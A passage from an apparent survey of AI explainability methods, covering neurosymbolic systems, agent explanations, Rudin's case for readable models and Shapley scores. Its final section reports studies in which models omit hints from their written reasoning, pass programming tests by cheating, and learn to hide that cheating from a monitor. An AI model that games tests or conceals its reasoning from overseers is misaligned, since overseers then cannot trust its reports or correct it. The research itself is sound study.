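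Researchers can also use the swapping test to train a network. Geiger and colleagues published a technique in 2022 that trains a network to match a readable causal model, and Michel--Delétie and Sarker include it among neurosymbolic methods in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*. The causal model guides the network's development, much as injected rules do. Researchers also avoid some of the difficulty of finding the right activations, because they decide in advance where in the network each value should be.

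### How much of this work anyone has tested

Research has shifted from explaining finished networks to building readable parts into them. Stan and colleagues analysed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, of which 79 were about extraction, 71 about injection and 123 about hybrid systems that use symbols to produce their outputs. There were 37 extraction studies in 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025. Over the same periods, injection studies rose from 18 to 42 and hybrid studies from 46 to 69.

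These figures are only a rough guide to the field. Software selected 535 of 3,749 candidate papers as representative before the reviewers chose which to include, so the proportions depend partly on the software's selection method. The categories also overlap. The review classifies one image-recognition system as extraction in its taxonomy and as a hybrid in its list of applications. Neither this review nor the one by Ciatto and colleagues has a category for minimal sufficient explanations or causal abstraction.

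The reviews found little evidence about whether the explanations work. Ciatto and colleagues found runnable programs for 87 of the 249 methods they covered, but did not count evaluations. Stan and colleagues describe studies with human participants as scarce but don't give a number. Michel--Délétie and Sarker examined 54 neurosymbolic papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022, all but two of them about interpretability. They cite only five of the 54 for including a user study. They also found that researchers don't often assess whether an explanation is consistent with how the system made its decision.

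One reason may be that many of these systems are explainable by design, so their developers see no need to check. Of the 34 papers that Michel--Delétie and Sarker classified by this criterion, 24 described such systems. Skipping the check is risky because of reasoning shortcuts, where a system can report its steps accurately while using a concept that means something other than its name. User studies seem about as rare in this area as in explainability research generally. Five papers out of 54 is 9%, close to the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found at machine-learning conferences.

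## Combining agent-based explanation with the other two

The hospital robot's turn into the long corridor depends on a network that labels the camera's view, written rules about routes, and the goal of delivering the samples. Methods for joining networks to logic cover the network and the rules but mostly ignore the goal. Programmers give BDI agents explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and explanations of these agents start from the goal but take the camera's label as given. Several groups have tried to explain all three together, and most of the results so far are definitions, designs or small demonstrations.

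### Explaining as making something easier to read

In *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, Ciatto and colleagues begin with the listener. An observer A, who can be a person or a program, gives any object X a score I_A(X) between 0 and 1 for how easily A can make sense of it. They call this interpretation, and it is subjective, since a nurse and an engineer may score the same object differently. Nobody has to measure the scores, because the framework only needs to know which of two objects an observer finds easier. Explanation is an operation E that turns X into a new object X′ = E(X), with the aim that

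I_A(X′) > I_A(X)

Suppose X is the robot's camera network and X′ is a decision tree that an engineer has extracted from it. If a nurse would rate the network 0.1 and the tree 0.7, the extraction counts as an explanation for her, but it might not for a colleague who has never seen a decision tree. Ciatto and colleagues regard the extraction itself as objective, because anyone can in principle repeat it and get the same tree.

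On this definition alone, a readable but false replacement would pass. A card with the words "every corridor is clear" is easier to read than any tree, so the nurse might give it 0.95. Ciatto and colleagues therefore add a fidelity condition. If M is the network, M′ its replacement and Z a set of inputs, M′ is admissible when

Δ(M(Z), M′(Z)) < δ

Here Δ measures how far apart the two models are on those inputs, and δ is a small threshold. A separate condition, clarity, requires that the observer can score some presentation of M′ higher than the presentation of M by more than a margin ε. A tree with 4,000 questions could easily be admissible but not clear. The card meets the clarity condition, but it is probably not admissible.

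Whether the card fails depends on Z, δ and Δ. If the network labels 950 of 1,000 photographs "clear", the card disagrees with it on 5% of the photographs and passes with a threshold of 10%. The framework also allows Z to be a single input, for explaining a single output. If that input is a photograph the network labelled "obstructed", a card with the words "every corridor is obstructed" matches the network perfectly.

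The choice of Δ matters too. Ciatto and colleagues describe it as a difference in performance. If that means accuracy, two models that each mislabel 100 of the 1,000 photographs would count as identical, even if they mislabel entirely different photographs and so disagree on 200. An engineer can avoid these problems by comparing the outputs one by one on a varied set of photographs with a strict threshold. But like any measure of fidelity, the condition only concerns outputs, so an admissible replacement may still be unfaithful.

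In the framework, agents are the two parties to a conversation. One offers an explanation, and the other can accept it, ask for more detail about part of it, or ask for a different one. The exchange fails if the explaining agent has no more detail to give before the listener understands. Ciatto and colleagues only outline this protocol. They assess the framework by showing that its definitions fit the categories in an existing survey of explanation methods, and they report no experiment.

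The model being explained is also a function from inputs to outputs, with no place for a goal or a plan. The framework therefore lets agents explain a trained model to each other or to people, rather than explain why an agent acted.

### Symbols as a shared language

Such a conversation needs words that both sides understand. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes explaining by pointing from explaining in symbols. Pointing requires only that both parties can see the same thing, and a heat map over a photograph works in much the same way. Pointing becomes unwieldy for decisions made over time. For example, someone who had to explain by pointing why they caught an earlier flight would need a video of everything that led up to it.

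In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues think people clearly need symbols to deal with AI systems, but they leave open whether the systems need symbols for their own reasoning. Debates about neurosymbolic AI often fail to separate these two questions. On this view, an agent could choose its actions with learned numbers that nobody can read, provided it also had an interface in the user's vocabulary.

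*Bridging the Gap* (2020) develops a method for building such an interface. The user names some concepts and supplies examples of situations where each does and doesn't apply. Software trains a small classifier to detect each concept. The user can then ask why the agent didn't do something else, and the software tries the alternative in a simulator. If the alternative fails, the software uses elimination to look for a missing requirement.

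Suppose the nurse asks why the robot didn't take the short corridor, and the simulated robot gets stuck there. She has defined three concepts: "door open", "lights on" and "samples on board". Any of them might be a precondition for driving through.

1. The software finds a simulated case where the robot got through with the lights off. It rules out "lights on" as a requirement.
2. It finds another where the robot got through without samples, and rules out "samples on board".
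3. "Door open" was true in every successful case and false when the robot got stuck. The answer is that the robot couldn't take the short corridor because the door wasn't open.

If the alternative works but takes longer, the software looks for a concept that makes an action take longer, such as a crowd that adds at least two minutes to the trip.

The detectors make mistakes, and one misread photograph in step 1 or 2 could eliminate the right answer. The method therefore also estimates how probable each explanation is, given how often the detectors are wrong. Even with accurate detectors, no combination of the nurse's three concepts can give the reason if the door was open and the real obstacle was a wet floor. When the software has eliminated every candidate, it can at least report that it needs another concept, whereas a policy graph gives no such warning if its designer left out something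 important.

The method has gone further than the 2020 framework. Its developers tested it on the video game Montezuma's Revenge and on versions of the puzzle Sokoban, and ran user studies, although they call it a first step. It needs a simulator, and an accurate one is much harder to get for a hospital than for a game. Someone also has to collect examples of every concept.

The explanation also comes from a small symbolic model of the task, which the software builds around the user's question. The explanation can show that the short corridor wouldn't have worked, which is often all the nurse wants to know. But it doesn't show that the robot avoided the corridor for that reason, because the software would give the same explanation for a robot that took the same route by always turning left at junctions.

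### Looking for beliefs and goals inside a network

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look for the agent's own reasons by trying to explain AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "a bed is in the short corridor". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition. A system might believe the proposition, want it to be true, or give it a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

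Agent-based explanation requires knowing which proposition a system represents and what attitude it has towards that proposition. Finding the active concepts in a network isn't enough, because a system that represents "harm" and "patient" might be representing that it should harm the patient or that it shouldn't. Even when the proposition is known, such as that there will be a war, the system might be predicting the war or wanting it.

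Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought logger", a program that takes the full details of a network and lists its most important attitudes as they change. For the hospital robot, the log might include:

- Goal: the samples reach the laboratory by ten.
- Judgement (credence 0.9): something obstructs the short corridor.
- Goal: take the long corridor.

A BDI agent already stores most of this information, because a programmer put it there. Recovering it from a network is difficult, because nobody wrote down any goals in the network. Chalmers would also like the log to show which attitudes led to which others, and which internal mechanisms were responsible. That would join an agent-based explanation to a sub-symbolic one.

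Chalmers uses two principles from philosophical theories of mental content to decide what an internal state represents. Under the information principle, a state represents beds if it occurs when beds are present. Under the use principle, a state represents beds if it leads to behaviour that makes sense around beds. Probes test for information, and interventions on a network's activations test for use.

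The best case combines evidence from a network's activations with evidence from its behaviour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When researchers changed the activations so that they represented a white piece on one square instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board. It's natural to say that the network had a belief about that square, at least in a minimal sense.

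Other results only partly fit an explanation in terms of beliefs. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect from a changed belief. But similar edits tend to work in only one direction. A prompt about a tower in Rome doesn't produce "the Eiffel Tower", whereas a person who believed the tower was in Rome would make both connections.

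Most of these methods test for one proposition that a researcher has already thought of, so they can't produce an open-ended log. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly overcame this limitation with probes that detect names and countries in a network's activations, then match each name to a country. Their system can list facts such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each one, though only for a simple artificial world. Chalmers finds sparse autoencoders more open-ended because researchers don't have to choose the features in advance, but they mostly identify concepts rather than whole propositions.

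Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. To train a probe for a belief about the Othello board, researchers can look at the board and label each example correctly. They have no similar way to label what an agent wants. When the agent that later ran past the coin was being trained, nobody could have known whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

Chalmers answers the common objection that AI systems have no minds, and therefore no beliefs, by using a looser notion of beliefs and goals that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. Researchers can then proceed without settling whether machines can think, but an entry in the log becomes a weaker claim than it sounds. For example, a nurse who reads that the robot "wants" to arrive by ten may also assume that it would mind being late, which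 the entry doesn't imply.

Another objection is that predicting a program doesn't require attributing beliefs and goals to it, since its calculations determine everything it does. Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict the program's behaviour better. But people can't follow billions of calculations, and such a description would leave out patterns that hold across many different calculations. This seems a good defence if the beliefs and goals in the log do predict behaviour, which researchers can test.

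Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that "belief" and "desire" are crude everyday terms that science should replace, and AI systems may fit them even less well than people do. Chalmers expects researchers to refine the categories, but thinks something like goals and models of the world will survive. Any system with beliefs and desires should at least tend to act in ways it believes will achieve what it desires, even if the rest of its psychology is unlike ours.

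The most troublesome objection in practice is that what a state represents may depend on the system's surroundings. In a hospital where every parked bed has a yellow sign beside it, the same activations could represent beds or signs. Chalmers suggests giving the thought logger facts about the environment, or settling for descriptions that depend only on the system's internal state. In this case researchers could also separate the bed from the sign and see which one the robot avoids, but they can't do that for every concept in a large network.

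Chalmers describes the paper as a rough draft and expects the work to take decades. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the following year come closer to a thought log than anything Chalmers discusses. One description they produced, that a model took its user for a native Russian speaker, reads much like a belief. But even accurate descriptions may not distinguish a belief from a goal or a supposition, because the training doesn't require it.

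### Robots that explain what they saw and what they wanted

Roboticists have a more direct reason to combine explanations, because their machines already have separate parts for seeing and planning. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) arranges explanations in a pyramid. Reactive explanations, at the bottom, describe how a system responded to its immediate inputs. Higher levels explain its behaviour by its beliefs and goals, then by what it expected others to do, and finally by cultural expectations. Each level usually draws on the ones below.

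Dazeley and colleagues use the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. A car might explain such a collision by reporting that it didn't recognise the person, that its goal was to stay in its lane for an approaching exit, or that it believed the person was giving way. The first explanation would come from its perception and the others from its goals and beliefs. According to the investigators' preliminary findings, the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact and determined 1.3 seconds before it that the car needed emergency braking. Its developers had disabled emergency braking to prevent erratic driving. An explanation limited to the car's perception, goals and beliefs would have left out the developers' decision, which mattered most. Dazeley and colleagues do allow for faults and wrong settings as a separate kind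 of cause.

In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) sort explanation techniques by the type of agent. A deliberative agent has a model of the world and plans ahead. A reactive agent responds directly to what it senses, as most agents trained by trial and error do. A hybrid agent combines both. The review describes ten deliberative approaches, three reactive ones and one hybrid, PeCoX.

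PeCoX, by Mark Neerincx and colleagues, has a perceptual half and a cognitive half. The perceptual half treats a trained model as a black box, estimates how far to trust a particular output, and explains why the model gave that output and not another. The cognitive half explains an action by the agent's goals, beliefs and simulated emotions, and takes those beliefs from the perceptual half. If the hospital robot used PeCoX, it could report that "something obstructs the short corridor" and add that the label was uncertain and would have been "clear" without a bright patch on the floor. The nurse would then learn about the sunlight and the robot's goal from the same answer. Sado and colleagues present PeCoX as a framework for creating such explanations, so the combination is still largely a proposal.

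The count of one somewhat understates how much the approaches have been combined. WHY-Plan, for example, is listed among the deliberative approaches although it runs on a hybrid robot controller. It explains a detour by comparing its own objective with the one a person probably has in mind. The explanation might be that its route is longer but less crowded.

The reactive group also includes a technique by Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah that resembles the shared-symbols proposal. Their software monitors a robot's controller and describes situations with yes-or-no classifiers, each linked to a phrase. If a co-worker asks when the robot inspects a part, the software finds the situations in which it does, searches for the combination of phrases that best covers them, and fills in a sentence. This works for both learned and hand-written controllers because it requires only observations of what the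 controller does.

Upol Ehsan and colleagues went further in making a reactive agent sound like a person. They recorded people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, then trained a network to produce similar remarks for the actions of a game-playing agent. This combines the language of the agent-based tradition with sub-symbolic methods. But the remarks reflect the reasons people gave for similar moves, and the agent may have chosen its moves for quite different reasons.

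### Few of the designs have become working systems

A newer review, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), covers self-adaptive systems, which are machines and software that adjust themselves while running, such as smart homes and autonomous ferries. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde kept 105 of the 507 papers they started with, and 92 of those were not themselves reviews. They sorted the 92 by technique rather than into reactive and deliberative. The three main groups were standard explainability methods such as LIME and SHAP, neural networks designed with explanation in mind, and a mixed group in which symbolic reasoning was the most common approach.

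Only 24 papers met Beyer and colleagues' definition of a self-explaining system. The system must explain its own behaviour while it is in use, and its explanations must include the important inputs, a reason, and the steps that followed. Beyer and colleagues exclude LIME and SHAP because a ranking of inputs doesn't give a reason, and plain activity logs because the user would have to work out the explanation from them. Eleven of the 24 use symbolic reasoning, but only two are based on beliefs and desires, and both are concepts without a full implementation.

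Beyer and colleagues rate the systems on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1 an explanation is available. At Level 2 the system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. At Level 3 it also provides explanations for different audiences, at Level 4 it can refine them in conversation, and at Level 5 it can explain all its behaviour, including hypothetical cases. Of the 24 systems, eight have reached Level 1 and five have reached Level 2. The other eleven are concepts or theory, rated by what their designers hope to achieve. The conversation that Ciatto and colleagues outlined in 2020 would need Level 4, which no system built so far in the review has reached.

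The scale gives more weight to initiative than to the quality of the explanation. The system in *Bridging the Gap* would probably rate no higher than Level 1 because it explains only when asked, yet it answers "why not?" in the user's own terms. The search also required words such as "self-explanation" or "self-diagnosis", so it would have missed many of the robots in the review by Sado and colleagues. Even so, the field is at an early stage, since almost half the qualifying papers describe systems that have not been built.

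One of the five Level 2 systems, by Étienne Houzé and colleagues, shows how a combination might work. It attaches a small explanatory component to each observable part of a smart home. A central program collects the components' reports and reasons about them to produce one text for the resident. In the hospital robot, one component could analyse the camera network while another reported which route rule had fired. Because each part can use a different method, the design is a more realistic starting point than a single theory of explanation. So far its developers have demonstrated it only as a proof of concept.

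### What logic-based agents have gained from machine learning

Other researchers start with agents that reason in logic and add learned parts to them. *Intelligent Agents from Symbolic to Neurosymbolic Systems* (Agiollo, Calegari and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work through 25 years of papers from one workshop on agents. Early papers mostly used logic to specify agents, coordinate them and check their behaviour. Work on learning became common only in recent years.

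Agiollo and colleagues expect two main benefits. Extracting rules from a network puts what it has learned into the same form as the agent's other knowledge, so an engineer can check it against the hospital's requirements and the agent can pass it on to other agents. Injecting rules into the network lets the agent's beliefs, or a norm such as "never block a fire exit", constrain what the network learns. Learned components can also do some of the agent's logical work faster, such as filling in missing facts, and they handle noisy data better.

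In one working combination, Fabio Aurelio D'Asaro and colleagues used machine learning on data from sensors and other sources, together with logical reasoning, to help therapists adjust exercises for patients recovering movement. The logical part makes the recommendations easier to understand for the patients who have to carry them out.

The evidence that extraction helps agents is more indirect. Agiollo and colleagues list successful uses including credit scoring, intrusion detection and fault diagnosis in space missions. In the credit-scoring studies, researchers extracted rules from a network that classifies applicants, and no agent with goals was involved. Agiollo and colleagues infer from this range that agents could benefit too. That is plausible for an agent whose network works with tables of data, but less so for the hospital robot, whose network works with photographs.

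## Whether an explanation must report how the output was produced

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to describe the computation that produced an output. Some think anything else is only a plausible story. Others think it is enough to give good reasons for the output in terms the listener can use, even if the system produced it in a different way.

This disagreement appears in all three traditions. MYCIN answered questions by listing the rules it had applied, but some later builders of expert systems stopped relying on that kind of trace. Mechanistic researchers look for the steps inside a network that caused an output, while a decision tree extracted from a network only has to match the network's output. A BDI agent's explanations come from the records it used to select its actions. The Frogger-playing agent's remarks were instead based on what people had said about similar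 moves. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that software can justify a decision even when nobody can interpret the system that made it.

### Building the explanation separately

Wick and Thompson (1992) argue in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that most expert systems explained their reasoning with little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained the systems better than the people who used them. They thought that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and bring in extra knowledge, so they used a separate problem-solving program, REX, to produce explanations.

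In one example, an expert system concludes that soil is eroding from under a concrete dam. REX explains this as a chain of causes: the erosion broke the drainage pipes, water drained too slowly, pressure built up under the dam, and the dam slid downstream. An engineer can check each link against what is known about dams, although the expert system reached its conclusion by a different route. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) calls the expert system's route the line of reasoning and REX's route the line of explanation.

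REX let its builders choose how closely the explanation followed the trace. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, dropped the trace altogether. Their tool, RIETO, explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. If a user asks why a plan has a certain cutting speed, RIETO searches its knowledge base in four steps:

1. Find every rule that recommends a cutting speed.
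2. Keep the rules that apply to this workpiece.
3. Keep those that agree with the plan.
4. Choose the most specific one.

The user can then ask for the rule's source and get the title of a textbook. RIETO can also explain a plan a person wrote, since it needs only the plan and the knowledge base. If every applicable rule recommends a speed other than the plan's, RIETO reports that it can't justify the plan and lists those rules. A trace would show only how the planning program arrived at that speed.

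Kühn and Birk ask whether this deceives the user, who might assume that the program used the rule on the screen. They accept the objection for developers, who have to check that the program applies its knowledge correctly. An end user mainly needs to know whether the plan is good. They compare three plans: the best possible one, the one the program produced, and the one best supported by the explanation tool's arguments. In their view, the user is misled if the plan supported by the arguments is far from the best possible one, and its distance from the program's plan hardly matters. They expect the tool's arguments to be better than the planner's, because the tool considers one detail at a time, while the planner has to ignore some of its knowledge to finish at all.

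This is a reasonable defence for a lathe plan, which a machinist can compare with a textbook or test on a piece of scrap. But the planner and the explanation tool share a knowledge base, so a wrong rule can lead to both a bad plan and an explanation that justifies it. The explanation also doesn't help the machinist predict what the planner will do with the next workpiece.

Wick points out that human experts also reconstruct their reasoning, filling gaps in their memory with textbook knowledge, and suggests that this may be partly why their explanations are so good. Reconstruction can also make their explanations wrong. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

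### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. She first objects to explanations that come from a stand-in, a second model that imitates the original. If the stand-in agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which ones.

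Even a stand-in whose outputs always match the model's can give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in American data, a stand-in could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race, and a defendant might then read that the model predicted an arrest "because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but the fit can't establish that.

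Rudin also describes practical problems with opaque scores. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and some judges may not realise they have to allow for it themselves. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

An explanation can leave out most of a model without misdescribing it. When a bank's model approved Maria's loan, the explanation "she has a guarantor, and that is enough whatever her income and debt" was exactly true of the model and much shorter. Rudin therefore goes too far in writing that explanations "must be wrong" because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. The argument works against stand-ins presented as reproducing a whole model, but it doesn't rule out a proven statement about one output, or an experiment that changes part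 of a network and records the result.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

The usual reason for using an opaque model is that it is more accurate. DARPA's announcement of its explanation programme included a chart in which accuracy rises as readability falls, and Ciatto and colleagues drew a similar one, which they acknowledged was informal. Rudin points out that DARPA's chart was not based on data. She calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and readability, particularly for tables of meaningful facts such as age, income and number of arrests.

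Rudin's best-known evidence is a model that fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team found errors in the data with the help of models they could read, and correcting those errors made a much bigger difference.

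Later comparisons on tables give a less comfortable picture. One of the strongest readable models is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each fact and sometimes a term for a pair of facts. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard that compares such models on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest (a collection of decision trees) fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the leaderboard as it stood in the autumn of 2026:

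| | All datasets | Predicting a category | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM (readable) | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost (hundreds of combined trees) | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| Best foundation model | 1,957 | 1,929 | 2,395 |

By these ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 65% of all datasets, but on only 59% of those that involve predicting a category, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Most of Rudin's examples are of this type. The foundation models, large networks trained on many other tables, should beat the EBM about 98% of the time, but they hardly existed when Rudin wrote. Simple linear formulas do much worse than the EBM, with a rating of 988.

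Elo ratings count wins but not their margins. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) reports the errors themselves, from one split of each dataset into training and test data. The EBM's error was 3% lower than the best opaque model's on the toxicity of chemicals to fish, but 11% higher on Miami house prices and 26% higher on a protein dataset. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models like the EBM lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many facts in combination, but remain competitive on small datasets.

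Other evidence favours Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against the trade-off. The paper's own study compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but includes no opaque ones, so it can't settle the question. It found that methods that search for the smallest model took significantly longer to train, a drawback Rudin concedes. Researchers are also trying to make normally opaque kinds of model readable. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that has readable features and beat other readable models on nearly every dataset tested, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tries to make foundation models readable by design.

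As Rudin argued, models of tabular data do not have to sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. But this trade-off is now common, and it has grown. A bank would have to measure how large it is on its own loan records.

A readable model also explains less than it may seem to. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can show significantly different patterns. One model might show risk rising steadily with age, while another shows a jump at 60. Each curve accurately describes its own model, but a doctor who takes either as a fact about patients could be mistaken.

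### Photographs and language

Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images, but argues that researchers can build some readability into them without losing accuracy. In 2019 her group published ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. It explains the classification by showing which parts look alike, such as the bird's wing and a wing in a training photograph. Its accuracy was within 3.5 percentage points of ordinary networks with the same basic design.

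The comparison still takes place inside a neural network. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes a person can barely see, including ordinary image compression, could greatly alter which parts ProtoPNet treated as similar. The explanation reports a step the model performs, but "looks like" means something different in the model than it does to a reader. Reasoning shortcuts in neurosymbolic systems create the same mismatch in meaning.

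Following Rudin's advice for language tasks would mean giving up most of the capability, and she didn't claim otherwise. Her argument is about high-stakes decisions, and she had not yet found one that needed a complete black box.

### When exact Shapley scores and logic disagree

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva published a more technical objection to the statistical tradition in 2023. Most criticism of SHAP concerns its approximations or the artificial records it creates. Huang and Marques-Silva instead calculated exact Shapley scores for functions small enough to write out in full, and found that the scores could still rank a logically irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to at least one minimal set of input values that guarantees the output.

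For example, suppose a bank needs three documents from each new customer. Its program sends a text reminder if the customer has agreed to receive texts and exactly one document is missing. If more are missing, a member of staff phones instead. Tom has agreed to texts and sent all three documents, and the program sends no reminder. Why didn't it send one?

The logical answer is that all three documents are in, which guarantees that there will be no reminder whether or not Tom agreed to texts. No other minimal set of facts guarantees this, because any document left unspecified could be the only one missing. The three documents are therefore relevant and Tom's consent is irrelevant.

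For the Shapley scores, treat all 16 combinations of the four facts as equally common. Three of them lead to a reminder, so the average chance of no reminder is 13/16, or 0.8125. The score for consent is the average change when that fact becomes known, over the possible orders:

| Documents already known to be in | Chance of no reminder | After adding Tom's consent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8125 | 0.625 | −0.1875 |
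| One | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Consent is equally likely to come at each of these points, so its score is the average of the last column, about −0.17. The four scores must add up to 1 − 0.8125 = 0.1875, which leaves about 0.12 for each of the three documents. Consent, the irrelevant fact, therefore has the largest score in absolute value.

Huang and Marques-Silva first found such functions by searching small ones, then proved that they exist for any number of features. They conclude that Shapley scores are an inadequate foundation for measuring how much features matter. Many people use SHAP by looking at the features with the largest scores, and here they would start with Tom's consent.

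A defender of Shapley scores can reply that they measure how a fact changes the expected result, not whether it guarantees that result. Customers who have agreed to texts are more likely to get a reminder, so learning that Tom has agreed should lower anyone's expectation that he won't get one. The negative score is therefore correct. Existence proofs also don't show how often the two rankings differ in models that banks use.

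The reply is sound, but it implies that SHAP is less useful than many of its users think. The question "Which facts decided my case?" is closer to the logical question than to the statistical one.

Several groups have proposed scores that are consistent with logical relevance. In 2023 Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey suggested scoring each feature by the share of minimal sufficient explanations that contain it. In a 2025 paper, Olivier Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva kept Shapley's rule but changed the quantity it divides. In one version, a set of facts is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. Only sets with all three documents guarantee the output for Tom, so each document gets 1/3 and consent gets 0. The new scores no longer show that consent makes reminders more likely, and they depend on proofs that are very hard to obtain for large networks.

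The old and new scores are both exactly true of the bank's program, but neither describes the steps the program runs. A rule that explanations must be faithful therefore doesn't settle which of the two Tom should get, and someone still has to decide what question he is asking.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The text looks like a trace of how the answer was produced, and the model takes its earlier words as input as it continues. But training rewards depend mostly on the final answer, so the text could omit something that influenced the model or argue for a conclusion the model had already reached.

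In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention in their written reasoning what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint to one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether it had mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

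Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models to compare two things in both directions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. They counted a pair only when the contradiction was systematic over repeated tries. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, so this failure may be rare in better models.

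These experiments mostly concern information that a model can use without writing it down. So does the evidence from natural language autoencoders that Claude Opus 4.6 may have taken the blackmail scenario for a test. A model can be swayed by a professor's opinion without reasoning about it in writing. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore distinguish written reasoning that rationalises an answer from written reasoning that the model needs to compute it. In 2025 they repeated earlier experiments with a harder version of the bad behaviour that took several steps to work out, and the models' text then revealed what they were doing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found much the same when it made the hints complicated. In Emmons's experiments, the models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions or repeated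 training against the monitor.

A model's written reasoning can also be useful when it isn't a complete account of how the output was produced. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 60% of the cheating when given only the first model's actions, and 95% when also given its reasoning. But when the researchers penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

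The evidence supports checking a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour that takes planning. It gives much less support for accepting that reasoning as an account of why the model preferred one job applicant to another, because a bias can affect the choice without being reasoned through. The line between these cases is not fixed, since newer models depend less on written reasoning.

### What would settle it for a given use

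Whether an explanation must report how a system produced its output depends on what the listener will do with the explanation, and often on whether they can check the output another way. An argument reconstructed afterwards may serve a machinist better than a trace of the program's steps, because the machinist can test a lathe plan. A judge given a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested can't test the prediction, and has to assess the score by how it was produced.

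Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for a high-stakes decision should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Her stricter version would ban the black box if a readable model performed equally well. The reporting rule seems easier to defend, because the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model varies so much between datasets. It would show how much accuracy a bank gains by using a black box, but not how much is worth giving up so that a refused applicant can check the reasons.

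An engineer who wants to repair a system needs to know what actually caused its behavior, and can test a proposed cause by changing it. If a heat map indicates that sunlight caused the hospital robot's detour, the engineer can cover the window and send the robot down the corridor again. If the robot still turns away, the explanation was plausible but wrong or incomplete.

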